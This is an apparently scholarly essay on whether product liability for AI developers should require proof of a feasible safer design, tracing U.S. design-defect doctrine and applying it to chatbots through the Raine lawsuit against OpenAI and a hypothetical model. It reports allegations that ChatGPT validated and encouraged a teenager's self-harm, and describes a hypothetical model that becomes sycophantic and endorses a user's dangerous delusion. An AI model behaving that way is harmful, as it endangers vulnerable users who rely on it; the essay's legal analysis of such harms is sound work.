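# Should AI Developer Liability Depend on Proof of a Feasible Safer Design?

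## Design defects and general-purpose models: the background

Under product liability law, a person injured by a product can sometimes recover money from the company that made or sold it. In a number of American states, a claimant who blames the product's design has to prove that the company could have used a "reasonable alternative design", meaning one that was feasible when the company sold the product and would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. Courts developed this requirement in cases about vehicles, machinery and other manufactured goods. Claimants are now bringing design claims over general-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data and can perform many kinds of task, and the requirement may fit those claims badly.

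One such claim concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued the company that August. Their lawyers allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that the chatbot encouraged his self-harm and kept the conversation going when it should have stopped. They argue that OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT's earlier rule of refusing requests about self-harm. (They date the rule's removal to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another.) They also argue that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide with the technique its software already used to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The family also wants mandatory age verification and parental controls for minors (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI disputes liability in a growing group of cases. Families with similar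 claims were still in court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33 on December 1.

The serious disagreement about alternative designs is whether a plaintiff must prove one to win a design claim. If so, the Raines' design claim against OpenAI fails if they cannot show a better design, however badly the chatbot behaved. Proving an alternative design is not enough by itself to establish liability. Even if the Raines show that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, they would still have to show, among other things, that ending them would have prevented the death.

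Requiring proof of a feasible safer design matters most when nobody knows how to build one. Suppose a model generates messages urging a distressed user to self-harm, and the best engineers in the field do not know what training would have prevented it. Under the requirement, the developer is not liable for the design. A defender of the requirement would call that fair, since no developer could have done better. A critic would answer that the developer chose to release a model it could not control, and that the injured person should not bear the loss caused by the developer's ignorance.

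Claimants often propose a safer alternative design even where the law does not require one. California has allowed design claims without such proof since 1978, yet the Raines' lawyers still name alternatives. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes similar pleadings in another suit against OpenAI, over the death of Zane Shamblin, where the claimants allege both that ChatGPT fell short of what consumers expect and that feasible safer versions existed. A concrete safer design helps lawyers persuade a jury, but that is not evidence that a claim should fail without one.

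### Negligence, strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so a court applying it examines what the defendant did. Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. In the standard example, a bottler runs a good inspection line, but a bottle with a hairline crack gets through and bursts in a waitress's hand. If nobody at the plant did anything unreasonable, she has no claim in negligence, but she can recover in strict liability because the bottle was defective.

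Strict liability still has limits. The legal scholar Keating, in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, points out that a perfectly good knife cuts people and a perfectly good pair of skis carries people into trees. Nobody thinks the maker should pay for every such injury. Something has to be wrong with the product, and lawyers sort what can be wrong into three kinds of defect:

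- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own plan, like the crack in the bottle.
- A *design defect* is a danger that lies in the plan itself and so is present in every unit made to that plan.
- A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious.

Manufacturing defects are easy to identify because a court can compare a cracked bottle with an ordinary one. That comparison does not work for design defects, because every unit has the same design. The court might instead compare the product with what buyers expected or with how a different design would have performed. The alternative-design requirement makes the second comparison compulsory.

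A harmful reply from a chatbot looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is probably inappropriate to classify even egregious flaws in these models as manufacturing defects. The Raines' lawyers plead defective design and failure to warn, each in both strict liability and negligence, but no manufacturing defect. Pleading negligence as well is prudent because it applies even if a court decides that a chatbot is not a "product", a question that remains unsettled.

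### From section 402A to the Third Restatement

For much of the nineteenth century, injured people could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change in this rule to the car. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer for negligence even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Mass production then prompted a second change. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that the public could no longer see how goods were made, and that manufacturers should be liable for defective goods without proof of fault. His court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in 1963.

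Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, took up the idea in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. A Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it. The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook. Under the section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm that results, even if it took every possible care.

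The drafters explained that a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what the community commonly knows about it. In their examples, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces, whiskey contaminated with fuel oil and butter tainted with poisonous fish oil are unreasonably dangerous. Good whiskey and good butter are not, even though the whiskey makes some people drunk and the butter may contribute to heart disease. This standard is the *consumer expectations test*, which Clune (2024) identifies as the original test for every kind of defect.

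Contaminated whiskey, however, has a manufacturing defect, and scholars disagree about whether the drafters meant to cover any other kind. As Pushaw recounts, George Priest argued that they meant only to make recovery easier in manufacturing cases. Keating considers that an overstatement and reads them as concerned more broadly with products that fail and injure people. The disagreement affects how far the later turn towards fault was a correction rather than a retreat, because if Priest is right, nobody ever decided that design claims should be subject to strict liability.

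Design claims multiplied after 1965, and the consumer expectations test handled them unevenly. Buyers of a complicated machine may not know how safe its maker could have made it. A product with an obvious danger may meet buyers' expectations even if a cheap guard would have removed the danger. Courts therefore turned to the *risk-utility test*, under which a design is defective when its risks outweigh its benefits. The test comes from negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

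In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court kept both tests and made failing either one enough for liability. A design can pass the balancing test and still fail the expectations test. For example, a high, narrow off-road vehicle may roll over on a paved road more readily than an ordinary buyer would expect, but the same shape lets it cross rough ground. The court also made its version of the balancing test harsher on manufacturers than ordinary negligence. The jury judges the design using the knowledge available at trial, and the claimant need not present a feasible alternative. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

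The Raines' lawyers invoke this law. They plead that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then encourage self-harm, and that the danger of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, far outweighed its benefits. They cite the old refusal rule and the copyright blocks as evidence for the second claim. A California jury could therefore reject every alternative design they propose and still find for them on consumer expectations, if the judge lets the jury apply that test. In 1994 the California court limited the test to products whose failures fall within users' everyday experience.

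By Keating's count, courts in at least eight states followed *Barker*. Others were less strict, and in the 1980s a political movement to limit tort claims targeted strict product liability. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. Under section 2(b), however, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant has to prove the alternative. The relevant knowledge is what was available when the company sold the product. This change can decide a case if the science has since advanced, as it did with asbestos. Consumer expectations no longer count as a separate test.

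Even here, proof of a safer design is not always required. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* notes a possible exception in the official comments for a product so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it. A general-purpose model seems unlikely to qualify, since people use one for so many ordinary tasks. Section 3 of the same Restatement also lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, though most of the cases it was written for involve manufacturing defects.

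Lawyers have disagreed from the start about whether section 2(b) summarised the law or changed it. The drafters claimed very substantial authority for their approach. Frank Vandall counted states in 1995, while the section was still in draft, and found that most did not support the requirement. In 2017 the Nevada Supreme Court could cite only eight states that used risk-utility as their sole test. Aaron Twerski, one of the drafters, argued in 2020 that courts were settling on risk-utility in practice, whether or not they realised it. These accounts differ partly because they measure different things. A court can balance risks against benefits without requiring the claimant to produce an alternative design. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of balancing, but that the "especially demanding" alternative-design test has not been widely adopted. Evidence that courts use balancing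 is therefore weak evidence that they accept the stricter rule. Keating objects that the Institute took a side in a live dispute and presented its choice as a summary of the law.

### The two burdens of proof

"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence to let a jury decide the point. If the Raines had to prove an alternative design and called no witness to testify that one was feasible, a judge could end that claim before the jury considered it. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the jury. If each side calls a credible expert and the jurors cannot choose between them, the side with this burden loses.

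Section 2(b) puts the burdens of production and persuasion on the claimant. Under *Barker*, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence on that question is evenly balanced, the finding would therefore be for the manufacturer under section 2(b) but for the claimant under *Barker*.

The burdens also matter in cases that never reach a jury. Ramakrishnan considers a chatbot that actively encourages a minor's suicide and expects that the claimant in a negligence suit would usually find enough evidence of carelessness to satisfy the burden of production. But he worries that having to find it makes litigation more expensive and uncertain, which lowers the settlement a claimant can obtain and may deter some from suing. The same reasoning applies to proof of an alternative design, perhaps with more force, since the claimant must then show what engineers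 could have built as well as what they did wrong.

### How developers make and offer a general-purpose model

A claimant who proposes a different design for a chatbot could propose changing any of several parts. The central part is the model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. It consists mostly of a vast collection of numbers called *weights*. In ordinary software, programmers write the rules that the program follows. Engineers choose a model's architecture, the broad structure that organises the weights, but an automated process sets the weights, so nobody can read through the result and find the line that produced a particular reply.

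The first stage is *pretraining*. The weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds the model a fragment of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Given "The cat sat on a", the model should learn to predict a word like "mat". After an enormous number of repetitions on data that includes much of the text on the internet, the model predicts text well, but it does not yet reliably answer questions or decline requests.

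*Post-training* supplies much of that behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, people (or increasingly other models) provide examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a second model that scores answers roughly as human graders would, then train the main model towards higher scores. They also use a related method that trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly to improve its ability in fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers can train a model at this stage to refuse dangerous requests, but the training only makes refusal more likely, and its effect can weaken. The complaint in the Raine case quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement, in August 2025, that its safety training may degrade over a long conversation.

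The old refusal rule that the family relies on probably belongs here. Edelson PC presents it as an instruction to ChatGPT, but its wording separates what "you" should do from what "the Assistant" should answer, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it for the people preparing and grading example answers. If so, restoring the rule would mean retraining the model, and nobody could be certain in advance how consistently it would then refuse.

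Developers add further measures around the finished model. A *system prompt* contains standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages, and developers can change it without retraining the model. *Filters* are separate programs that check what goes in or comes out. In *monitoring*, software or human reviewers look for worrying patterns across a user's messages over time. Developers can also check a user's age or close an account. *Safeguards* are measures meant to reduce harmful behaviour, and they include all of these as well as safety training.

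The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that OpenAI neither ended a conversation nor alerted his parents in response. On their account, OpenAI failed to connect a detector it already had to a response it already used for copyright. They also allege that the same software gave the last image he uploaded a risk score of zero. That supports their claim that the system was unsafe, but it also makes it harder to argue that an alternative design would have worked if it depended on the detector at that moment.

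How the developer offers the model determines which of these safeguards it can keep in place. Most leading developers run their models on computers they control and provide access through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The company that offers the model to users in its own service is the *deployer*. It may be the developer itself, as with ChatGPT, or another business that writes its own system prompt and sometimes fine-tunes its own copy. In either case, the developer can monitor how people use the model, change the safeguards and cut off access.

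Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it, which may weaken or remove any safety training it had. The developer can improve the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded or end a conversation on someone else's computer.

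## What a claimant must prove under the alternative-design test

A claimant who relies on section 2(b) of the Third Restatement has five things to prove about the design. The product posed a foreseeable risk, and a different design was available when the company sold it. That design would have made the product safer overall, at an acceptable cost in money and usefulness. Finally, leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". (She also has to show that the design caused her own injury.)

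### The five elements

The evidence in the Supreme Court of South Carolina's *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010) related to nearly all of these points. Jesse Branham was riding in the back of a Ford Bronco II, a small SUV, when the driver turned around to quiet the children. The vehicle drifted off the road, the driver steered back too sharply, and it rolled over and threw Branham out.

The risk was foreseeable, since Ford's engineers had worried about stability while the vehicle was still a prototype. Section 2(b) does not cover dangers that nobody could reasonably have discovered. Keating discusses protective latex gloves that gave some health workers disabling allergic reactions, a risk that was not reasonably knowable when the maker sold them. A claimant would lose on those facts under section 2(b), but Wisconsin's highest court upheld a verdict against a glove maker in 2001 because it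 applied the consumer expectations test.

Branham proposed the MacPherson strut as his alternative, a front suspension that many small cars and trucks already used. Ford's engineers had wanted it, but management preferred the Twin I-Beam suspension from Ford's larger trucks, which the marketing executives thought of as part of a tough truck. The Twin I-Beam took up more room, so the engine had to sit two or three inches higher, which raised the centre of gravity and made a rollover more likely.

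The alternative must have been available at the time of sale. Branham's lawyers showed the jury a memorandum and a film from 1989, although Ford built the vehicle in 1986. The court found enough evidence of an alternative without them, but it overturned his $31 million verdict and ordered a new trial, partly because the later material had prejudiced Ford.

A proposed alternative design fails the test if it would have saved the claimant but endangered other people just as much. In an Illinois case, a drunk driver hit James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort from behind at high speed. His seat gave way, and he suffered a fatal head injury. Ford argued that yielding seats protect people better across the whole range of crashes, most of which are slower. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted section 2(b), recount the case in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) and agree with the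 Illinois court that the jury should have weighed Ford's argument. Similarly, a federal court in Virginia threw out a claim about a missing battery cut-off because the claimant's expert had never considered whether the device would make the car more dangerous in other accidents.

A claimant must account for any usefulness or enjoyment that the safer design would sacrifice, as well as any added expense. Branham had evidence that the MacPherson strut would have been no more expensive and would have kept the features that buyers wanted. A New York court dismissed a claim over a lacquer sealer, partly because the volatile solvent that made it dangerous also made it dry quickly. When a customer sued over burns from coffee that a restaurant served at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit, the court excluded her expert because he had not compared the safety of cooler coffee with the enjoyment people would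 lose.

Almost any product could be made safer, so the claimant must also prove the last element, that the product was "not reasonably safe" without the change. The Supreme Court of South Carolina repeated the old example of a bicycle, which is safer with lights and a bell but is not defective just because it lacks them. New Jersey Courts add, in the notes to a model jury charge, that a design is not defective merely because the claimant's proposal is better on balance.

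### Weighing the change: B < PL

Twerski and Henderson write that they set out to put Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Hand, a federal judge, proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < PL.

B is the burden of changing a product's design, meaning the added cost and any lost usefulness. P is the probability of the injury the change would prevent, and L is the size of the loss if that injury happens. PL is therefore the expected loss the change avoids.

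Suppose a company sells 10,000 cutting machines without guards. Guards would cost $200 a machine, or $2 million in all (B), and would prevent 30 injuries of $100,000 each, or $3 million in losses (PL). Because B is less than PL, the company should have fitted the guards. The result is the same for a single machine, where a $200 guard would prevent an expected loss of $300 (a 0.3 per cent chance of a $100,000 injury).

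Small changes to the facts reverse the answer. If the guard also slows the work and costs users $1.5 million in lost output, B rises to $3.5 million and the claimant loses. She also loses if the guard traps fingers and causes 12 new injuries of the same size, because it then prevents a net 18 injuries, worth $1.8 million. At the original cost of $2 million, she needs evidence that the guard would prevent more than 20 injuries, and the manufacturer will dispute that estimate.

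This calculation does not include the value of the machine as a whole. Even if the machines earn their owners $50 million and cause only $10 million of injuries, the design is still defective without the guard. Twerski and Henderson call this a marginal analysis because it weighs one change to the product. The legal scholar David Owen, whom the South Carolina court quotes, calls it "micro-balancing". If nobody can think of a workable guard, there is no B to compare with PL, and the claim fails however large PL is.

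Juries rarely get figures as precise as these. The drafters' official comments on section 2(b) list factors to weigh, including the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the warnings, production costs, maintenance, appearance and consumer expectations. Twerski and Henderson explain that consumers' expectations of a product affect how they use it, and so affect P. A buyer who thinks a vehicle is as stable as an ordinary car will probably take corners faster.

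### What counts as proof

The claimant usually needs an expert, but the comments to section 2(b) are meant to keep the burden manageable. The expert does not have to build a prototype, and testimony is enough if it reasonably supports the conclusion that the company could have adopted the design in practice. The claimant does not have to give exact costs and benefits, since she may have little access to the data. A similar product already on the market, with lower risk and a comparable price, can serve as the alternative.

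Some cases need no expert. The comments give the example of a soft toy with hard plastic buttons that come off easily and could choke a small child. Jurors can see for themselves that the maker could have made the buttons part of the fabric.

Judges can be more demanding than the comments suggest. Under the *Daubert* standard, which federal courts and many state courts apply, a judge can exclude expert evidence as unreliable, and a lack of testing counts against it. Inadequate testing led federal courts in New York to reject proposed designs for a child-proof cigarette lighter and for a coffee maker that had scalded an infant. So although section 2(b) may not require an expert to build a prototype, a judge may exclude the expert's testimony without one.

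### Products that nobody can make safer

The possible exception for very dangerous products of little use comes from comment e to section 2(b), which calls such a design "manifestly unreasonable". Its example is a novelty cigar that explodes and sets fire to the smoker's beard. A court might find the cigar defective even if no safer exploding cigar were possible.

Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this comment, opposed what they call category liability, in which a court finds a whole class of products defective although nobody could redesign it. Their standard example is alcoholic drinks. Removing the alcohol would make the drinks safer but ruin them for the majority who do not abuse them. The drafters thought legislatures should decide whether to allow such products. Critics replied that some products are too dangerous to sell in any form. By their own account, the drafters then wrote the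 narrow comment to "bear hug" the idea and, they hoped, disarm it.

By their account it worked, since no court relied on comment e to impose category liability in the following ten years. Iowa's highest court refused to apply the comment to a trampoline. In a 1997 dissent, the federal judge Guido Calabresi argued that it might cover "Black Talon" bullets, which opened into sharp claws on impact. His example also shows how much the outcome depends on how the product is described. Many people value the uses of bullets in general, but it is harder to name a use for the claws.

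*Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, written by a judge, defends section 2(b) as practical and workable, except possibly for the section's treatment of egregiously unsafe products.

### How the states differ

A strict Texas statute has required claimants since 1993 to prove a "safer alternative design", meaning one that would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the company's control. Courts enforce this requirement closely. In 2001 a federal appeals court overturned a jury verdict against a ladder manufacturer because the claimant's expert had never evaluated the risks of the design he proposed.

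California almost reverses the burden of proof. Under its standard jury instruction 1204, which implements *Barker v. Lull*, the manufacturer must justify the design once the claimant proves that it was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Jurors still consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had.

It is hard to predict when a California judge will let the jury apply the consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors*, the 1994 decision that limited the test, the state's Supreme Court gave easy examples, such as a car that explodes at a stoplight or catches fire in a two-mile-an-hour collision. California appeal courts have since disagreed about airbags. One allowed the test in 1995 for a driver whose airbag had injured her in a low-speed crash, and another refused it in 1999 on similar facts. The judge in the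 Raine case could face the same difficulty with a chatbot.

The Florida Supreme Court rejected the alternative-design requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, a 2015 asbestos case. It disapproved a state appeal court's decision that had applied the Third Restatement, and it kept the consumer expectations test. Florida juries are not always instructed on that test, however. Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, reports a later case in which an appeal court allowed the trial judge to instruct the jury on the risk-utility test alone. A Florida claimant therefore need not prove an alternative design, but she may still have to win the argument about risks and benefits.

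In *Branham*, by contrast, the Supreme Court of South Carolina made the risk-utility test the only test for design claims and required evidence of a feasible alternative. In its view, the state's courts had already been looking for such evidence. The legislature had adopted section 402A in 1974, along with the official comments from which the consumer expectations test comes, but the court decided that this did not prevent it from following the American Law Institute's newer work.

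Connecticut's rule falls in between. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), shipyard workers sued over hand injuries from vibrating tools. The state's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design, partly because a product can be unreasonably dangerous even when no better design exists. It kept the ordinary consumer expectations test for simple cases and used a balancing test for complicated products. In *Bifolck v. Philip Morris* (2016), the court again declined to adopt the Third Restatement, but it tightened the balancing test. A claimant who uses that test must now prove either that a reasonable alternative existed or that the design was manifestly unreasonable. Manifestly unreasonable design, an exception the Restatement's drafters hoped to limit, is thus a regular route to liability in Connecticut.

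The number of states that follow the strict requirement is hard to determine. Twerski and Henderson counted twenty-five jurisdictions in 2009, five of them by statute. Their count is generous because it includes New York, whose highest court recognises a separate consumer expectations claim, and Rhode Island, whose highest court had not yet decided the point. It also includes Arkansas and Utah, whose statutes refer to consumer expectations, because courts there had dismissed claims that lacked an alternative design.

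States have also moved in both directions since 2009. Wisconsin's legislature required proof of an alternative design in 2011, overriding the latex glove case. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in 2014 and let claimants use either test. Florida and Nevada then rejected the requirement. There is no settled national rule, so a company can win in Texas and lose in California on the same evidence about the same product.

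Perhaps the formal rule matters less than these differences suggest. Twerski (2020), in *An Essay on the Quieting of Products Liability Law*, looked at the seventeen states that allow recovery on consumer expectations. In fifteen of them, he found no case in which the claimant had failed to offer an alternative design. This is good evidence about how lawyers try cases, but it does not show that the requirement is harmless, since a search of decided cases misses people who never sued because they could not afford an expert. The rule has also sometimes decided the outcome. In 2007 a Florida appeal court upheld a smoker's verdict against a cigarette company on consumer expectations, although she had presented no evidence of an alternative design.

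### The case for the requirement and the objections

The drafters argue mainly that a jury needs something to compare the product with. If jurors hear only that a car seat collapsed and a man died, they may call the seat defective simply because the result was terrible. If they have to decide whether Ford should have used a stiffer seat, they can weigh one design against the other. Twerski and Henderson say the consumer expectations test leaves the outcome to "the jury's whim". Since people's expectations differ, a manufacturer could be liable whichever design it chose.

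Jurors would still have to weigh alternative designs if the law asked what a *reasonable* consumer would expect. *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) argues that a reasonable consumer can expect only a reasonably designed product with reasonable warnings. Jurors would therefore have to compare alternatives to decide what design was reasonable.

This argument is strong for car seats and weaker for products that fail at a familiar task. In another New York case, a television shopping channel advertised a roasting pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey. The handles were so small that the buyer could grip them with only two fingers of each hand. The turkey tipped as she lifted it out, and the hot fat burned her foot. A jury applying the risk-utility test found for the defendants, but a federal appeals court held that she was also entitled to an instruction on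 consumer expectations. The pan might be good overall and still be unsafe for the turkey in the advertisement, and jurors could understand that without comparing it to an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson would treat the case as one about a broken promise, which is plausible, but the jury could still use the advertisement as a standard for judging the pan.

Defenders of the consumer expectations test also think its critics underrate jurors. Clune argues that jurors can be trusted to weigh expert evidence. Her argument fits California's version of the test less well than others, because the state's Supreme Court refused in *Soule* to let experts tell jurors what safety consumers should expect.

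A deeper objection is that the requirement turns strict liability back into negligence. Suppose the guard in the earlier example costs $4 million and would still prevent only $3 million of injuries. Leaving it out is reasonable, so under section 2(b) the 30 injured people bear the loss. Keating thinks a business should pay for the characteristic risks of its products, even when nobody was careless, and spread the cost among those who benefit from them. On that view, the company might still sell the same machine without the guard, but it would pay the $3 million and could recover it through slightly higher prices.

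Twerski and Henderson answer that making companies pay for all the harm their products cause would be unworkable, because users would have less reason to be careful and no insurer could cover the losses. But Keating would still require a defect, and would leave users responsible for misuse and for dangers they knowingly and unreasonably accept. He has difficulty defining a defect as something other than the lack of a better design, and he concedes that it is often very hard to separate a design's risks from the risks of how people use it.

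Other critics object to the burden on claimants. New Hampshire's highest court rejected the requirement for this reason in 2001, and Wisconsin's complained in the glove case that section 2(b) made strict liability harder to prove than negligence. The comments about prototypes and obvious cases soften the rule. Twerski and Henderson also reply that anyone who weighs a product's risks against its benefits is already comparing it with an alternative. Their argument addresses what the jury should decide, but not why the claimant must supply the evidence. California courts weigh alternatives while requiring the manufacturer to justify its choice of design.

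The law firm Bradley (2014) quotes one commentator who linked the project to special interest groups aligned with the drafters, and another, Frank Vandall, who thought the alternative-design requirement contradicted the basic policies of product liability law. A rule can be sound regardless of who benefits from it, so Vandall's criticism is more useful.

The hardest case for the requirement is a dangerous product that nobody knows how to make safer. Twerski and Henderson argue that a product can be unreasonably dangerous only because the company should have either designed it more safely or not sold it at all. They would leave the second judgement to legislatures, because a court that condemns a whole class of products is in effect regulating an industry. But a company that has to pay damages can still sell the product, although large enough awards would have much the same effect as a ban.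 Their argument is also more convincing for alcohol and cigarettes, which legislatures have taxed and regulated for generations, than for a new product that no legislature has considered.

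## What counts as the design of a general-purpose model

A claimant who has to propose a different design must first identify something that counts as design. Jesse Branham could do this easily, because Ford's engineers had drawn one suspension and could have drawn another. The Raine family's lawyers similarly allege, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated Adam's most harmful thoughts. OpenAI's engineers chose some of what shaped those replies, such as the feature that remembers earlier chats, but nobody at the company wrote the replies or set the model's weights by hand.

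A hypothetical case, based on one of Ramakrishnan's, illustrates the difficulty. A developer writes an excellent system prompt telling its model to correct dangerous false beliefs. The model does so in short conversations, but after about a hundred messages it starts to agree with whatever the user believes. The developer tested only short conversations, and testing longer ones would have revealed the problem. A man with heart disease becomes convinced that his pills contain poison. He discusses this with the model for several days, stops taking the pills when it agrees with him, and has a heart attack.

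His lawyers could look for fault in eight places. The table starts with the choices that fit the word "design" most easily.

| What the developer chose | What the man's lawyers could plead |
|---|---|
| Interface features | The app should have ended the conversation after fifty messages, or should not have carried his suspicions from one chat into the next. |
| System prompt | Nothing, because nobody could have improved the wording. |
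| Filters | A separate program should have recognised talk of poisoned medicine and directed him to a doctor. |
| Post-training objective | The developer should have rewarded the model less for pleasing users and more for correcting them, especially late in a conversation. |
| Training data | The developer should have removed text in which people encourage one another's delusions. |
| Decision to release | The developer should have withheld the model, or offered it only to a small group at first. |
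| Amount of testing | The developer should have tested conversations of several hundred messages. |
| Human monitoring | An employee should have read his conversation and stepped in. |

### Features, instructions and filters

Memory, age checks and automatic endings are ordinary software. Programmers write the rules, so a claimant can describe the alternative as precisely as they could describe a guard for a cutting machine. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a federal case in California that applied this reasoning to young people's claims against social media companies. The judge examined the platforms feature by feature and, despite an early challenge, allowed design claims about missing parental controls and screen-time limits to go ahead.

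Much of what claimants want from OpenAI is of this type. In the Shamblin case, McGuireWoods reports, the claimants propose that ChatGPT escalate crises as well as refuse or end conversations about self-harm. The Raines want age checks, parental controls and, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*, quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The audits differ from the other proposals because they would not change ChatGPT unless OpenAI acted on the results.

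The law firm Tyson & Mendes lists the features that the Raines blame: memory, a human-like manner, "heightened sycophancy" (a tendency to flatter and agree), a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. Programmers can switch off a memory feature, but they can only make sycophancy less likely, by changing the model's instructions or training. A claimant who proposes "a less sycophantic ChatGPT" therefore still has to say which change would produce that result.

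Ramakrishnan accepts that the system prompt can plausibly count as part of a model's design. If the prompt told the model to put great weight on pleasing users, and the model then confirmed someone's delusions, the claimant could propose different wording as a safer design. Sometimes, though, the deployer wrote the prompt, so the developer didn't choose the wording. Nor could the heart patient propose a better prompt, because his developer's prompt was already as good as anyone could make it.

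The man has a better chance if he argues that the developer should have added a filter. A filter is often a trained model itself, so nobody wrote out each of its judgements, but the developer decided whether to include one, much as Ford chose a suspension. The man's lawyers would not have to explain the filter's inner workings. They would need evidence that adding it was feasible and would have made the product safer.

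### What people choose in training

Developers also choose what to reward in post-training, so a claimant can propose a different objective. The effect of that change is harder to predict than the effect of a new car suspension, because training determines how the model behaves under the new objective. A developer that rewards its model more for correcting users may get one that catches dangerous beliefs, or one that argues with people about everything.

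Training data is similar. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts different data or a different training technique as a possible alternative design, along with interfaces that make human oversight easier. He would even allow a claimant to propose a product without AI, although that may not be a reasonable alternative if it lacks the advantages that made the AI worth using. A conventional leaflet about the heart patient's pills would have been safer, but it could not have answered his questions.

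### "Discovered rather than designed"

Ramakrishnan thinks design is sometimes the wrong thing to ask about. He describes a model's weights as "discovered rather than designed" because an automated process finds them in pretraining. A model can therefore acquire a dangerous tendency that nobody chose and that its system prompt does not mention. He argues that the injured person's real complaint may be that the developer released the model without testing it enough.

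Ramakrishnan expects California's jury instruction on alternative designs to confuse jurors in such a case or, at best, to get them to consider the developer's testing only indirectly. Under the state's negligence instruction, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation, so they would directly consider how much testing the developer did and how much it should have done.

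The heart patient's case partly supports him. Testing does not change a product, so longer test conversations would have protected the patient only if the developer had acted on the results, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a filter. If such a measure would have worked, the patient's lawyers can offer it as an ordinary alternative design. The lack of testing explains why the developer did not adopt it, but the lawyers can win the design claim without mentioning the tests.

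Suppose instead that nobody knew how to remove the tendency or block its effects. The developer could then have responded to the tests only by withholding the model or restricting who could use it. Withholding a product is not an alternative design, so the man's claim would probably fail under section 2(b), even if the jury thought the release was reckless. In California the claim could continue, because the developer would have to prove that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strongest for dangers that developers can detect but cannot yet fix.

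Lawyers on both sides of design cases argue about testing. Jacob Irwin's lawyers allege in their *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, intentionally curtailed safety testing and rushed ChatGPT onto the market. They attribute his injuries to "deliberate design choices". In its answer to the Raines, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

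Sharkey had already answered a related criticism from the scholar Bryan Choi, who objected that product liability treats an AI system as an object and minimises the human work behind it. She replied that a claimant can cite many of a developer's choices, including how it cleaned the training data, which hyperparameters it picked and how it tested the model. (Hyperparameters are settings that engineers fix before training, such as how far each correction moves the weights.) Ramakrishnan, writing two years later, calls this "true enough" but thinks a focus on the finished product will sometimes distort the importance of these choices.

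Sharkey's reply is convincing for data and hyperparameters, because changing either produces different weights and so a different product. It is less convincing for testing. The heart patient's lawyers could tell the jury that the developer had tested only short conversations, but section 2(b) would still require them to propose a fix.

Her approach still has the advantage, despite Ramakrishnan's criticism, of locating fault in the product instead of in the developer's practices. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, whom she quotes, favour product liability for insecure software for that reason. If every developer tested only short conversations, a jury deciding negligence might excuse this one for following industry practice, but a jury comparing the model with a safer one would have less reason to.

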